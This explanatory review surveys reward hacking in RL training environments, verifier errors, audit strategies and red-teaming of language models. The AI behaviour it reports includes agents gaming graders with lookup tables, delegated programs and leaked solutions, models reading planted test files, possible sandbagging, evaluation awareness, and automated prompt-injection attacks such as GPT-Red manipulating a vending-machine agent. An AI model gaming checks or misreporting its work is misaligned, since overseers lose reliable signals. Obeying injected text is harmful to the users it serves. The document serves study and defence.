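Attackers look for shortcuts and can miss a grader that is merely too lenient. Rajan ran an attacking agent on 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results such as fitted parameters, and the agent passed none of them. Rajan then corrupted correct outputs in known ways, such as rescaling them, and submitted them to the graders of 40 tasks. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results, and Rajan repaired four of them. The fifth accepted a susceptibility map with its values multiplied by 1.34, and fixing that grader requires a specialist to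 decide how much error the method may have.

Skilled labour does not guarantee a grader without loopholes either. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attacker then found loopholes in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

### Auditing during training

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit that continued while a policy trained. The 120-billion-parameter model, which works as a team of agents, trained in 147 environments. The developers had audited the environments before launch, yet they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some fixes dealt with crashes or impossible tasks, but many closed loopholes. The developers first noticed many types of fault in the policy's attempts rather than in code review.

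Every one to three days, they examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They searched the logs for signs such as attempts to read the grader's files, and looked for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, which often meant that a constant answer was earning credit. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the submitted work and checked what it did. They grouped the loopholes by mechanism:

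| Mechanism | What went wrong | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | Feedback or error messages revealed answers, rubrics or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Constant-answer floors | The same answer every time earned much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program that agents had to write from scratch passed the work to an existing one | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | Agents could find the solution in files, version history or online, or alter something the grader trusted | 14 |
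| Reward design | Reward rose with the number of tool calls, or passive play scored as well as active play | 11 |
| Lookup tables | A program stored answers to the public test cases | 2 |

An environment can appear in more than one row.

One delegation case involved an environment that requires a database server written in Rust. One submission was a Rust program that only started a server written in Python. A sandbox should have prevented this, but it had never worked, and the grader had been running submissions without it. The developers now inspect the source code and the build, because a program's behaviour at run time does not show who wrote it.

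One agent asked to build a C compiler instead submitted a lookup table of the correct outputs for the public test programs. The environment renamed variables and changed spacing before grading to defend against this, but the table ignored such changes and matched all 518 altered programs. The submission scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest one. Deeper rewrites of the test programs made the table fail 98.6% of the time. Zarov and colleagues regard using new programs for every build as the complete fix.

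When developers closed one loophole, the policy often switched to another. In one set of bug-fixing tasks, the developers removed the real fix from the version history. The policy then downloaded the fix from the internet in 24 of 66 audited sessions. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

Constant answers have a more general remedy. In a graphics environment, 93% of the visible compilation tests expected the compilation to fail, so a program that always failed got 93% of them right. Youden's J, one of the corrections the developers used, removes this advantage:

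J = (share of valid cases accepted) + (share of invalid cases rejected) − 1

A program that rejects everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, a coin flip averages 0, and a perfect program scores 1. Testing a grader with constant or empty answers takes almost no effort and doesn't require a skilled attacker.

### How reward can rise while correctness falls

A training curve will not reveal most of these faults. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training with an automatic checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then

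C = p(1 − q)

Suppose the share of responses that pass the tests, p, rises from 50% to 90%, while the share of passing responses that are incorrect, q, rises from 20% to 70%. The average reward rises by 40 percentage points, but the share of correct responses, p(1 − q), falls from 40% to 27%. That share falls whenever p times the rate of increase in q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of increase in p.

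As with a reward model's errors, updates can make wrong responses that the grader accepts more common, and their initial share affects whether this happens. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness improved when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong.

The researchers then trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of responses were correct. When the researchers properly checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the training updates, 95.2% of test responses were correct. The setup favoured hacking because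 the model had already learned from examples that included hacks.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can reliably detect wrong responses that the checker accepted from the training record alone. If the checker gives a wrong response and a right one the same reward, the record looks the same whichever one is wrong. The Avalon auditors did find hacks in their logs, but they used their own knowledge of what each task required, which the proof assumes the monitor lacks.

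### Where to spend expensive checks

Developers often have a stronger check, such as a longer test suite, that costs too much to run on every response. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied where to use it in a common training method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. Suppose k of the K responses in a group pass the cheap check and the rest all receive the same lower reward. A passing response then gets an advantage, the weight with which the update reinforces it, of

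√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))

In a group of 16 responses, a hack has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only response that passes, 0.97 if eight pass, and 0.25 if 15 pass. An undetected hack therefore does the most damage in a group with few passes, so Li and colleagues check those groups first and continue until the budget runs out.

The penalty for a detected hack matters too. In Li and colleagues' LeetCode environment of programming problems, a pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If a group had four detected hacks and twelve failures, giving each hack 0.5 would make all sixteen rewards equal, and the update would do nothing to discourage hacking. Li and colleagues instead give each detected hack 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5, which is as far below the reward for a failure as the reward for a pass is above it.

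The experiments started from a model that hacked in 24% of its responses, and the budget allowed strong checks on a third of the passes. Hacking fell close to zero within about ten steps in all three repetitions when low-pass groups were checked first. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, used about twice as many checks, and 36% to 52% of responses were hacks late in training. In a second environment, an arithmetic game called Countdown-Code, the low-pass method used only 28% as many checks as checking every pass, and the two methods' accuracy was within about two points.

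Li and colleagues assume that the strong check is reliable, and they used an automatic one. At the start of the LeetCode run, hacks alone made up about 62 of the 256 responses per step, so the budget required at least 20 strong checks at that step. A longer test suite can run that many checks, but a specialist reading each program could not keep up for long.

### Planted loopholes

Audits that tell a model to cheat measure how weak a grader is. To learn whether a model will cheat without being told to, researchers can plant a loophole and watch whether the model uses it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put a folder containing the reference solution and the grader's tests inside each of 89 tasks. Software recorded every access to these files, so no judge was needed to count the accesses.

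With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general instruction to avoid unintended shortcuts lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 15.9%. Gemini's rate rose to 59.8%, but the rise could be chance because there were fewer than 90 attempts per condition. When the instruction named the folder and forbade reading it, GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the files, but Gemini still did in 16.3% of tasks. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, since a developer cannot name a loophole that nobody has found.

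Accessing the planted files is not always an attempt to deceive. In one session without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The count also misses every hack that doesn't involve the planted files, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. They built on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired release. But Rajan had found four wrong submissions that passed the previous version's graders, and the repairs fixed none of the faults that let them pass.

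A model's response to one kind of loophole also doesn't predict its response to another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other tests of reward hacking. All four hacked in 78–100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by violating the task's specification, but none did so in more than 2% of tasks on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often of the four but hacked least on ImpossibleBench.

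### Whether leaky graders harm the model

Rajan found wrong rewards in published training data. Developers had fine-tuned a coding model on 5,016 sessions, each selected because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the reference fix, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of them wrong, including one that removed security checks from a login service. No person reviewed these verdicts, and Rajan did not measure how the patches affected the model.

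In the most direct experiment, training with weaker tests barely harmed ability. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a standard benchmark. The versions differed only in the tests used for reward. One used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a stricter set of about 105. After 400 steps, averaged over five repetitions, the version with stricter tests was 0.20 percentage points ahead on held-out tasks. The upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Two other small models also stayed within the margin.

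The original tests passed some programs they should have failed, which inflated the measured reward by 8.37 points. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. But the share of such programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same errors.

The pattern of hacking was different in the environments that Li and colleagues used, where it already appeared in about a quarter of responses before their experiments began. Much of the contrast is probably due to the kind of error. In Countdown-Code, one trick works on many tasks, so every reward for it strengthens the same habit. The 55 programs in Zhang's largest category of wrongly rewarded programs were all different, and learning one task's bug is unlikely to help with the next. Zhang also tested only small models in short runs.

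Held-out accuracy could miss another kind of harm. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Zarov and colleagues, found that models that learned to hack real coding environments went on to misbehave more broadly, including by sabotage. Zhang did not test for this, and suggests that honest-looking bugs may lack the element of cheating that makes misbehavior spread. A developer who cannot fix every loophole should therefore start with those that allow deliberate tricks that work across many tasks.

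## Red-teaming the trained policy

Repairing a reward model or a grader removes known causes of bad behaviour, but only tests of the policy can show how it behaves after training. The tester supplies prompts, documents or simulated situations and looks for failures in what the policy writes or does. Some failures appear only under attack, but others, such as flattery, appear in ordinary use, and a tester who is trying to force the policy to misbehave can easily miss them.

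### Planning a campaign

A red-teaming campaign begins by naming a specific failure to look for. It should be something anyone with the logs can check, such as whether an agent sent a private file to an outside address, because people will disagree about whether a response is "unsafe".

The next step is to decide what the tester may see and change. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) sets out such rules for a model of the same name, which OpenAI trained to attack its other models. The model mostly attempts prompt injection, which means planting text in something a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows an outsider's instructions instead of its user's. It may change one tool result or a few minor files, but not the file that holds the user's standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the content it will alter, and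 it can try a limited number of attacks on the target. Sometimes it also sees the target's full record of work and token probabilities. Outsiders attacking a finished product rarely know that much, so success rates under these rules describe an unusually well-informed attacker.

Developers also decide which safeguards to leave on. Switching off the filters around a model shows what the policy does by itself, but it overstates how often attacks would succeed against the finished product and can make the test dangerous. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that after incidents in its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. It also began monitoring its remaining web-search tests in real time.

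Then, before the first attack, the tester sets the number of attempts and writes down what will count as success. A tester who keeps going until something works, or who widens the definition after reading the responses, can report almost any success rate. Afterwards, a person checks the recorded successes, or a random sample if there are thousands. They should also check some of the recorded failures, because the judge may have missed successful attacks.

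### Attempts and scenarios

An attack success rate can count attempts or scenarios, and the two figures may be far apart. A scenario is one goal in one setting, such as getting an email assistant to leak a password. An attempt is a single try at it. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 100, the probability that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A developer could therefore truthfully report a 2% attack success rate for a model that an attacker could probably break in an afternoon.

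The 87% assumes that every scenario is equally hard. If two scenarios in a hundred fail every time and the other 98 never do, the average failure rate per attempt is still 2%, but only 2% of scenarios have failed after 100 attempts at each. An average of 2% per attempt is therefore consistent with anywhere from 2% to 87% of scenarios failing at least once in 100 attempts. A reader needs the per-attempt rate, the scenario-level rate and the number of attempts to know whether a policy fails consistently on a few scenarios or occasionally on all of them.

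Attempts are often not independent either, because a good attacker learns from each refusal. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to its target and compared separate tries with a single session in which the attacker could revise its work. The attacker broke more scenarios in the single session, especially when it had many queries. Extrapolating from first attempts therefore tends to understate what a persistent attacker can do.

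Researchers have published rates under both definitions. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports the share of harmful objectives for which the target produced a harmful response. Wallace and colleagues report the share of scenarios with at least one success in some experiments and an average over attempts in others.

### When the judge of success is wrong

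Campaigns with thousands of attempts rely on an LLM judge or a program to decide which ones succeeded. Errors in this judging matter more as the policy improves and fewer attacks succeed. Suppose 1% of 10,000 attacks really succeed. A judge that detects 90% of real successes will find 90 of the 100. If it also wrongly counts 2% of the 9,900 failed attacks as successes, it adds 198 false ones. The reported success rate is then 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the reported successes are false.

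In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) examined this problem at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They trained an attacker against guardrails, the checks that screen requests to a model and its responses, in a financial-services setting. In each round, the attacker wrote 12 attacks for each of four goals. For many goals, an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then scored how well the response complied with the written policy under attack. A score below 0.25 out of 1 counted as a break, and the attacker's reward was one minus the score. When the judge wrongly scored a response as a break, the error inflated the break count and also taught the attacker to repeat whatever had earned the false credit.

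The researchers selected 274 attacks that the judge had counted as successful but whose explanations seemed to describe some other kind of bad behaviour. One researcher read each case, with no second reviewer, and found that none of the attacks had achieved its goal. Some of the responses may still have broken a different rule. For example, a chatbot that leaks a customer's phone number has failed, but the leak is not evidence that an attack on its rules about investment advice worked. Because the researchers chose suspicious cases, the sample does not show how common such errors are.

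Other false successes came from failures in the test setup. If a guardrail is offline, or lets everything through when it crashes, an attack can appear to have bypassed it. Liu and colleagues therefore do not count an attempt as a success if the response is empty or the verdict is unreadable, and they leave those attempts out of training.

The attack can also be invalid. In one task, the attacker had to disguise a given piece of personal data so that a detector would overlook it, but could trivially fool the detector by leaving the data out. In a comparison of ways to check that the data was present, using 800 pairs of an attack and a piece of data, an older LLM check wrongly reported the data as present in 13.5% of the cases where it was absent. The best alternative tested, a commercial model called Jev, did so in 2.5%.

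Switching to a different judge does not show which judge is right. Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false breaks, or 81%, but a judge that never credited any attack would have rejected all of them. On a larger set of recorded responses, Jev credited only 66.5% of the breaks that Opus had credited. Without human labels, nobody can tell how many of the rest Jev missed and how many Opus credited by mistake. Another model, Laya, agreed with Opus 92.3% of the time after training on Opus's verdicts, but that training would also have taught it Opus's errors.

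LLM judges do better on narrow questions. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, first uses software to confirm that the agent took no forbidden action and left the database in the right state. GPT-4.1 then judges only whether the agent explicitly refused. Two people who labelled 100 of these conversations without seeing its verdicts agreed with it 95% of the time on average. But a refusal is visible in the text, so this agreement is weak evidence of how well a judge assesses harm.

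### Testing the policy and the reward model together

The same prompt can test a policy and the reward model that trains it. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, use a language model called the Safety Mentor to write each prompt along with two responses, one harmful and one safe. The policy answers the prompt, and an LLM judge rates the harm in its answer from 0 to 5. Meanwhile, the reward model scores the mentor's two responses. The results fall into four groups:

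| | Policy answers safely | Policy answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model gives harmful content a low score** | No failure | Policy wrong: retrain the policy |
| **Reward model gives harmful content a high score** | Reward model wrong: retrain the reward model | Both wrong: retrain both |

Further training is least likely to correct a failure when the policy already produces a harmful answer and the reward model gives it a high score. A tester who examined only the policy would see the bad answer but wouldn't learn that training rewards it.

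The mentor builds each prompt from four components: a harmful topic, a persona, a task and a style of argument. When an attack works, ARES makes its components more likely to appear again by multiplying the weight of each by

1 + 0.2 × (h / 5) + 0.2 × min(s / 40, 1)

where h is the judge's harm rating and s is the reward model's score. ARES then caps the weights and rescales them to add up to 1. A very harmful answer with a reward-model score of zero multiplies the weight by 1.2, and one with a score of 40 or more multiplies it by 1.4. The search therefore drifts towards prompts that defeat both models. This paid off, since policies repaired with data from the adaptive search gave safe answers to 95% of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 88% when ARES chose components uniformly.

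Liang and colleagues tested a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. In nine hours on eight GPUs, the search produced 4,000 samples, and 63.5% of its attempts exposed a vulnerability. Repairs took another four hours. The researchers compared the result with the same two-stage repair using 10,800 general-purpose safety comparisons:

| Measure | Before safety training | After general safety data | After ARES |
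|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe answers, StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe answers, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused, XSTest | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Correct answers, general knowledge (MMLU) | 48% | 61% | 56% |

The repair starts with the reward model because its scores guide the policy's training, and the original scores are known to favour some harmful answers. When the researchers retrained only the policy, using the original reward model and 3,000 successful prompts, its HarmBench score rose from 75% to 86%. This suggests that training with a flawed reward model can still make a policy considerably safer. The full repair reached 91% with only 2,000 samples, so the amount of data probably does not explain why it did better. The researchers do not report repairing the two models in the opposite order.

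A second round of attacks exposed vulnerabilities only 4.3% of the time. Liang and colleagues describe many of the remaining failures as ambiguous and say that removing the last few would make the policy refuse too much. In another experiment, a policy trained without the data meant to prevent needless refusals gave safe answers to 99% of StrongReject prompts but refused 19% of harmless requests.

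The 4.3% applies to the kinds of attack that ARES can compose. Its prompts are single text messages, and Liang and colleagues did not design it for long conversations, tool use or attacks that append optimised strings of characters. It is unknown whether the results carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

The same LLM judge steered the search and scored the safety benchmarks, so any harm it consistently overlooked would be missing from both. Three LLM security researchers checked 100 of its verdicts. They agreed with every "safe" verdict and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. That is reassuring about obvious refusals and obvious harm, but the sample is small, and security researchers may not be qualified to judge advice on medicine or chemistry.

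### Training an attacker alongside its targets

The attacker in ARES changes only which components it combines. OpenAI instead trained its attacker, GPT-Red, together with the models it attacks, a method called self-play. In each round, a defender is partway through a task, such as searching the web. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender send out private data, and a place to insert its attack. It can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The defender then resumes its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns reward for both resisting the attack and finishing its task, so that it doesn't learn to stay safe by abandoning every task.

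As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning reward and GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as in its recent reinforcement learning of production models.

An attacker under this much pressure will exploit flaws in the scoring if it can, so Wallace and colleagues used software and LLM checks to give a reward of zero to invalid attacks, such as those that change something a real attacker could not reach. For attacks that ask directly for forbidden content, the checks also reject prompts that already contain the content and ask only for a translation, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

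Checks on the attack cannot fix a faulty test for success. In one exercise, the defender's instructions banned emojis and symbols. An attacking model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the reply as a violation. The researchers report that their attackers often exploited ambiguities of this kind. Only someone who reads the attacks counted as successes will notice that they exploited a loophole in the grader and that the defender did nothing wrong.

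Trained attackers also tend to repeat themselves, as Perez and colleagues found in 2022. In OpenAI's early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths forced it to look for each one's particular weakness. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and replayed each successful attack against the other eight, many attacks failed to transfer, as expected if the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one attacker and one defender in alternation and saw the variety of attacks collapse during training, and two recent remedies did not prevent it. A defender trained that way may resist few attacks beyond those its attacker used most.

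GPT-Red's average success rate was well above that of human contestants on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest. The researchers removed the contestants' attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones for the same scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Part of GPT-Red's advantage came from being able to practise on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the contestants without that access and did much better with it, though still worse than GPT-Red.

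The comparison tests how well an attacker can exploit a situation that somebody else devised. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, OpenAI still uses human testers and sometimes has GPT-Red search for variations on an attack that a person invented.

GPT-Red has also successfully attacked a real AI agent, which runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talks to customers through a messaging service. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the real agent to sharply cut the price of an item, order an expensive product and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

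OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, and measured the result in several ways:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks it in the contest scenarios | Below 4% of attempts succeed, on average |
| Replay of the human contestants' attacks | None succeeds |
| Hardest held-out attacks, datasets and domains | It resists between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |

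The automatic grader recorded one success among the human attacks, but a person who checked it found a grading error. Replaying these attacks is the easiest of the tests because the contestants wrote them for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

The held-out sets are harder. For one of them, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area of use, and all of agentic coding. In the worst case, nearly half the attacks still succeeded, although labelling and grading errors mean that even a perfect model might not reach 100% on some tests.

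The 4% figure is an average over attempts. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, 25 independent attempts on each would break about 64% of them, but if a few scenarios accounted for all the successes, the share of scenarios broken would stay near 4%. OpenAI ran the contest scenarios without the other safeguards its products have, so real attackers should succeed less often.

OpenAI built the attacker, most of the tests and the model under test. It had also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the model's resistance to more of them may not extend to an attacker trained elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. A similar exchange of attackers would provide better evidence. Anthropic has its own automated attacker, built to match or exceed the combined findings of its bug-bounty participants against its biological-weapons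 safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists that goal as completed in October 2026, again on the company's own assessment.

### Long conversations and refusals

GPT-Red has been trained less on attacks that unfold over a conversation, which people carry out easily. Single-message tests are a poor substitute for testing these attacks. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 proprietary models and found that attacks succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time with single messages, and 7.89% to 88.30% of the time in conversations where the attacker could adapt. The two tests also ranked the models differently, so a buyer who relied on single-message results could choose a model that is more vulnerable in conversation.

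Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Anthropic recommends testing whole conversations because people often extract harmful information gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. In an example from the paper, reported by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and the plan is clear only from the whole conversation.

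Anthropic counts a conversation as a failure if any of the model's responses is inappropriate. This rule is sensible because a single response can cause harm, but it makes failure rates depend on conversation length. A model with a 2% chance of failing at each turn would fail 26% of 15-turn conversations (1 − 0.98^15). Comparing two models on this measure therefore requires conversations of similar length.

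A tester who writes all the user's messages in advance cannot respond to what the model says, so Anthropic has a second language model play the user. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulated user has a persona, a hidden goal and objectives for particular turns. These stay the same for every model under test so that the conversations are comparable, while the wording adapts to each reply. Five experts rated several candidate simulators for realism without knowing which model was which, and the developers chose Claude Sonnet 5.

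How the simulated user behaves can change the result. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulates teenagers who vary in how much they disclose, whether they accept help and whether they object when a chatbot sets a limit. Objections made chatbots more likely to fail on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse. A prompt written with teenagers in mind cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. A test with one cooperative, forthcoming user would have missed many of these failures.

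A conversation has more turns than a single message and also contains more information, and either could explain a difference in how an assistant responds. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a design that separates the two. Researchers gave three assistants the same user messages individually, combined into a single prompt, and as a five-turn conversation.

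Anthropic's other main objection is to scoring models by their refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but it leaves a person in crisis without support or directions to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that would enable harm. It therefore recommends measuring needless refusals as well as harmful answers, as Liang and colleagues did.

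Judging whether a response partly helps with a harmful request is harder than counting refusals. An LLM judge may pass a response that contains harmful information because it also includes a warning. Anthropic also warns that judges can favour longer responses and models from their own developer. It recommends that subject experts help define an appropriate response, and that developers check automated judges against human experts.

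### Failures that nobody provokes

Attacks show what someone can make a policy do, but not whether it will flatter a user who merely shares a business plan or hide a failed step from an employer who trusts its report. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws the same distinction between capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and alignment tests, which have to determine whether it will actually misbehave.

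To look for unprovoked failures, a tester sets up a situation in which misbehaviour would be possible or convenient and lets the policy choose what to do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several failures the company tests for in this way: bypassing an explicit denial of access, concealing an obstacle that stopped the agent from finishing a task, deleting something without permission, and carrying out an unauthorised request from another agent. Fixed tests like these are useful for tracking known problems from one model to the next, but not for finding new ones.

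Auditing agents let testers cover hundreds of scenarios without writing the dialogues themselves. A tester describes a scenario in a few sentences, and a language model acting as auditor plays the user, invents the results of any tools the policy calls, and steers the conversation towards moments where the policy could go wrong. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and flattery, and testers read the transcripts it flags. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, works this way, and its conversations can run to 30 turns.

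The auditor has to apply pressure carefully. If it keeps insisting that the policy should lie, a lie shows only that the policy gives in to insistence. If it applies no pressure, most conversations will be uneventful. Failure rates from an audit also depend on the choice of scenarios, so a 3% deception rate does not mean 3% of real conversations contain a lie. Partly for this reason, OpenAI supplements its tests with observations of models in training and in use.

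Testing for some failures requires an elaborate setting. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of how a model might behave while assisting researchers inside an AI company. The institute developed the tests and has applied them in collaboration with Anthropic, so the results do not come solely from a developer testing its own model.

### When a model recognises the test

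A simulated workplace is useful evidence only if the policy would behave the same way in a real one. Policies increasingly notice the difference. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects figures from Anthropic's automated audits of its own models:

| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test influenced a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
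| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

To get these figures, an investigator reviews each transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings link the model's awareness of a test to something it chose to do. In other transcripts, the model may have noticed a test without any visible effect. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2. A reader cannot tell whether the audits made the model look better or worse than it is.

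OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. In that study, at least, awareness of being tested distorted the failure rates more than the comparison between models.

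A model could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises Anthropic's concern that a misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes.

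Developers are trying to make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI warns that this work has to continue with each new model, because an environment that seems real to one may look artificial to the next.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that a clean assessment lowers the estimated risk only if the assessment reliably detects misalignment. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If an assessment would expose the fault 90% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1%. If the model usually recognises the assessment and behaves well, so that the fault would be exposed only 20% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance only to about 8%. Most of the developer's confidence must then come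 from what it knows about how it trained the model.

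## What expert testers add to automated search

An automated attacker can try thousands of prompts overnight, but experts can catch problems it would miss. Which problems they catch depends on their expertise. Some testers are skilled at getting a model to break its rules, whatever the topic. Others know a subject, such as medicine, biology, law or software. A few know in detail how a particular model is meant to behave, perhaps because they helped write its rules.

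Skill at attacking models mainly helps testers find failures. Subject knowledge matters most for recognising failures, since a layperson can't tell that a drug dose is wrong. It can also help testers find them, because a specialist knows which questions are dangerous. Knowing how the model is meant to behave helps with both, because testers who know the rules can spot gaps in them and can tell a breach from a merely odd response.

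### Skill in attacking

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, and others to stop prompt injections. The defences added instructions to the prompt, trained the model on known attacks, screened text with a separate filter, or ran a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the papers proposing them had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

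The earlier papers mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. In one automated method, a language model writes candidate attacks and a second model scores each result from 1 to 10. The program shows the first model a selection of past attempts with their scores and prompts it to write better ones. The program could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

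The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, but did not know which defences might be active. The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common:

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| Fixed attack from the benchmark | 0% |
| Automated search, one run per scenario | 69% |
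| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| All participants together | 100% |

The gap between 69% and 100% overstates the human advantage. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so the table compares hundreds of people with one run of a program. Results varied a lot between runs, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have broken more scenarios. The best participant did about as well as the program, breaking only about two more scenarios, and the other two people who tried all 29 did worse than it. As a group, however, the participants found weaknesses that the single run missed.

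The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so continuing the same run would probably have gained little. A crowd avoids this problem because each person starts with different ideas.

Nasr and colleagues list further reasons for caution. Contest entrants range from experts to beginners, so their average performance is a poor measure of what an expert can do. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, and each attempt takes a person far longer than it takes a program.

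Success rates per submission are especially hard to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with a filter called PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The prize rules may explain part of the difference, because they rewarded the shortest successful attack, which encouraged people who had already succeeded to keep submitting.

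The comparison from the 2025 contest is also a year old, and OpenAI's GPT-Red has since outperformed human contestants on average in scenarios that other people had devised. The contest is therefore weak evidence that people still outperform the best programs once somebody has chosen the scenario and the goal.

People may have more of an advantage when nobody has defined the attack in advance. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security. They found two software flaws, which they at first thought nobody could exploit because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, which worked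 about half the time. In certain circumstances, the combined attack would have let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

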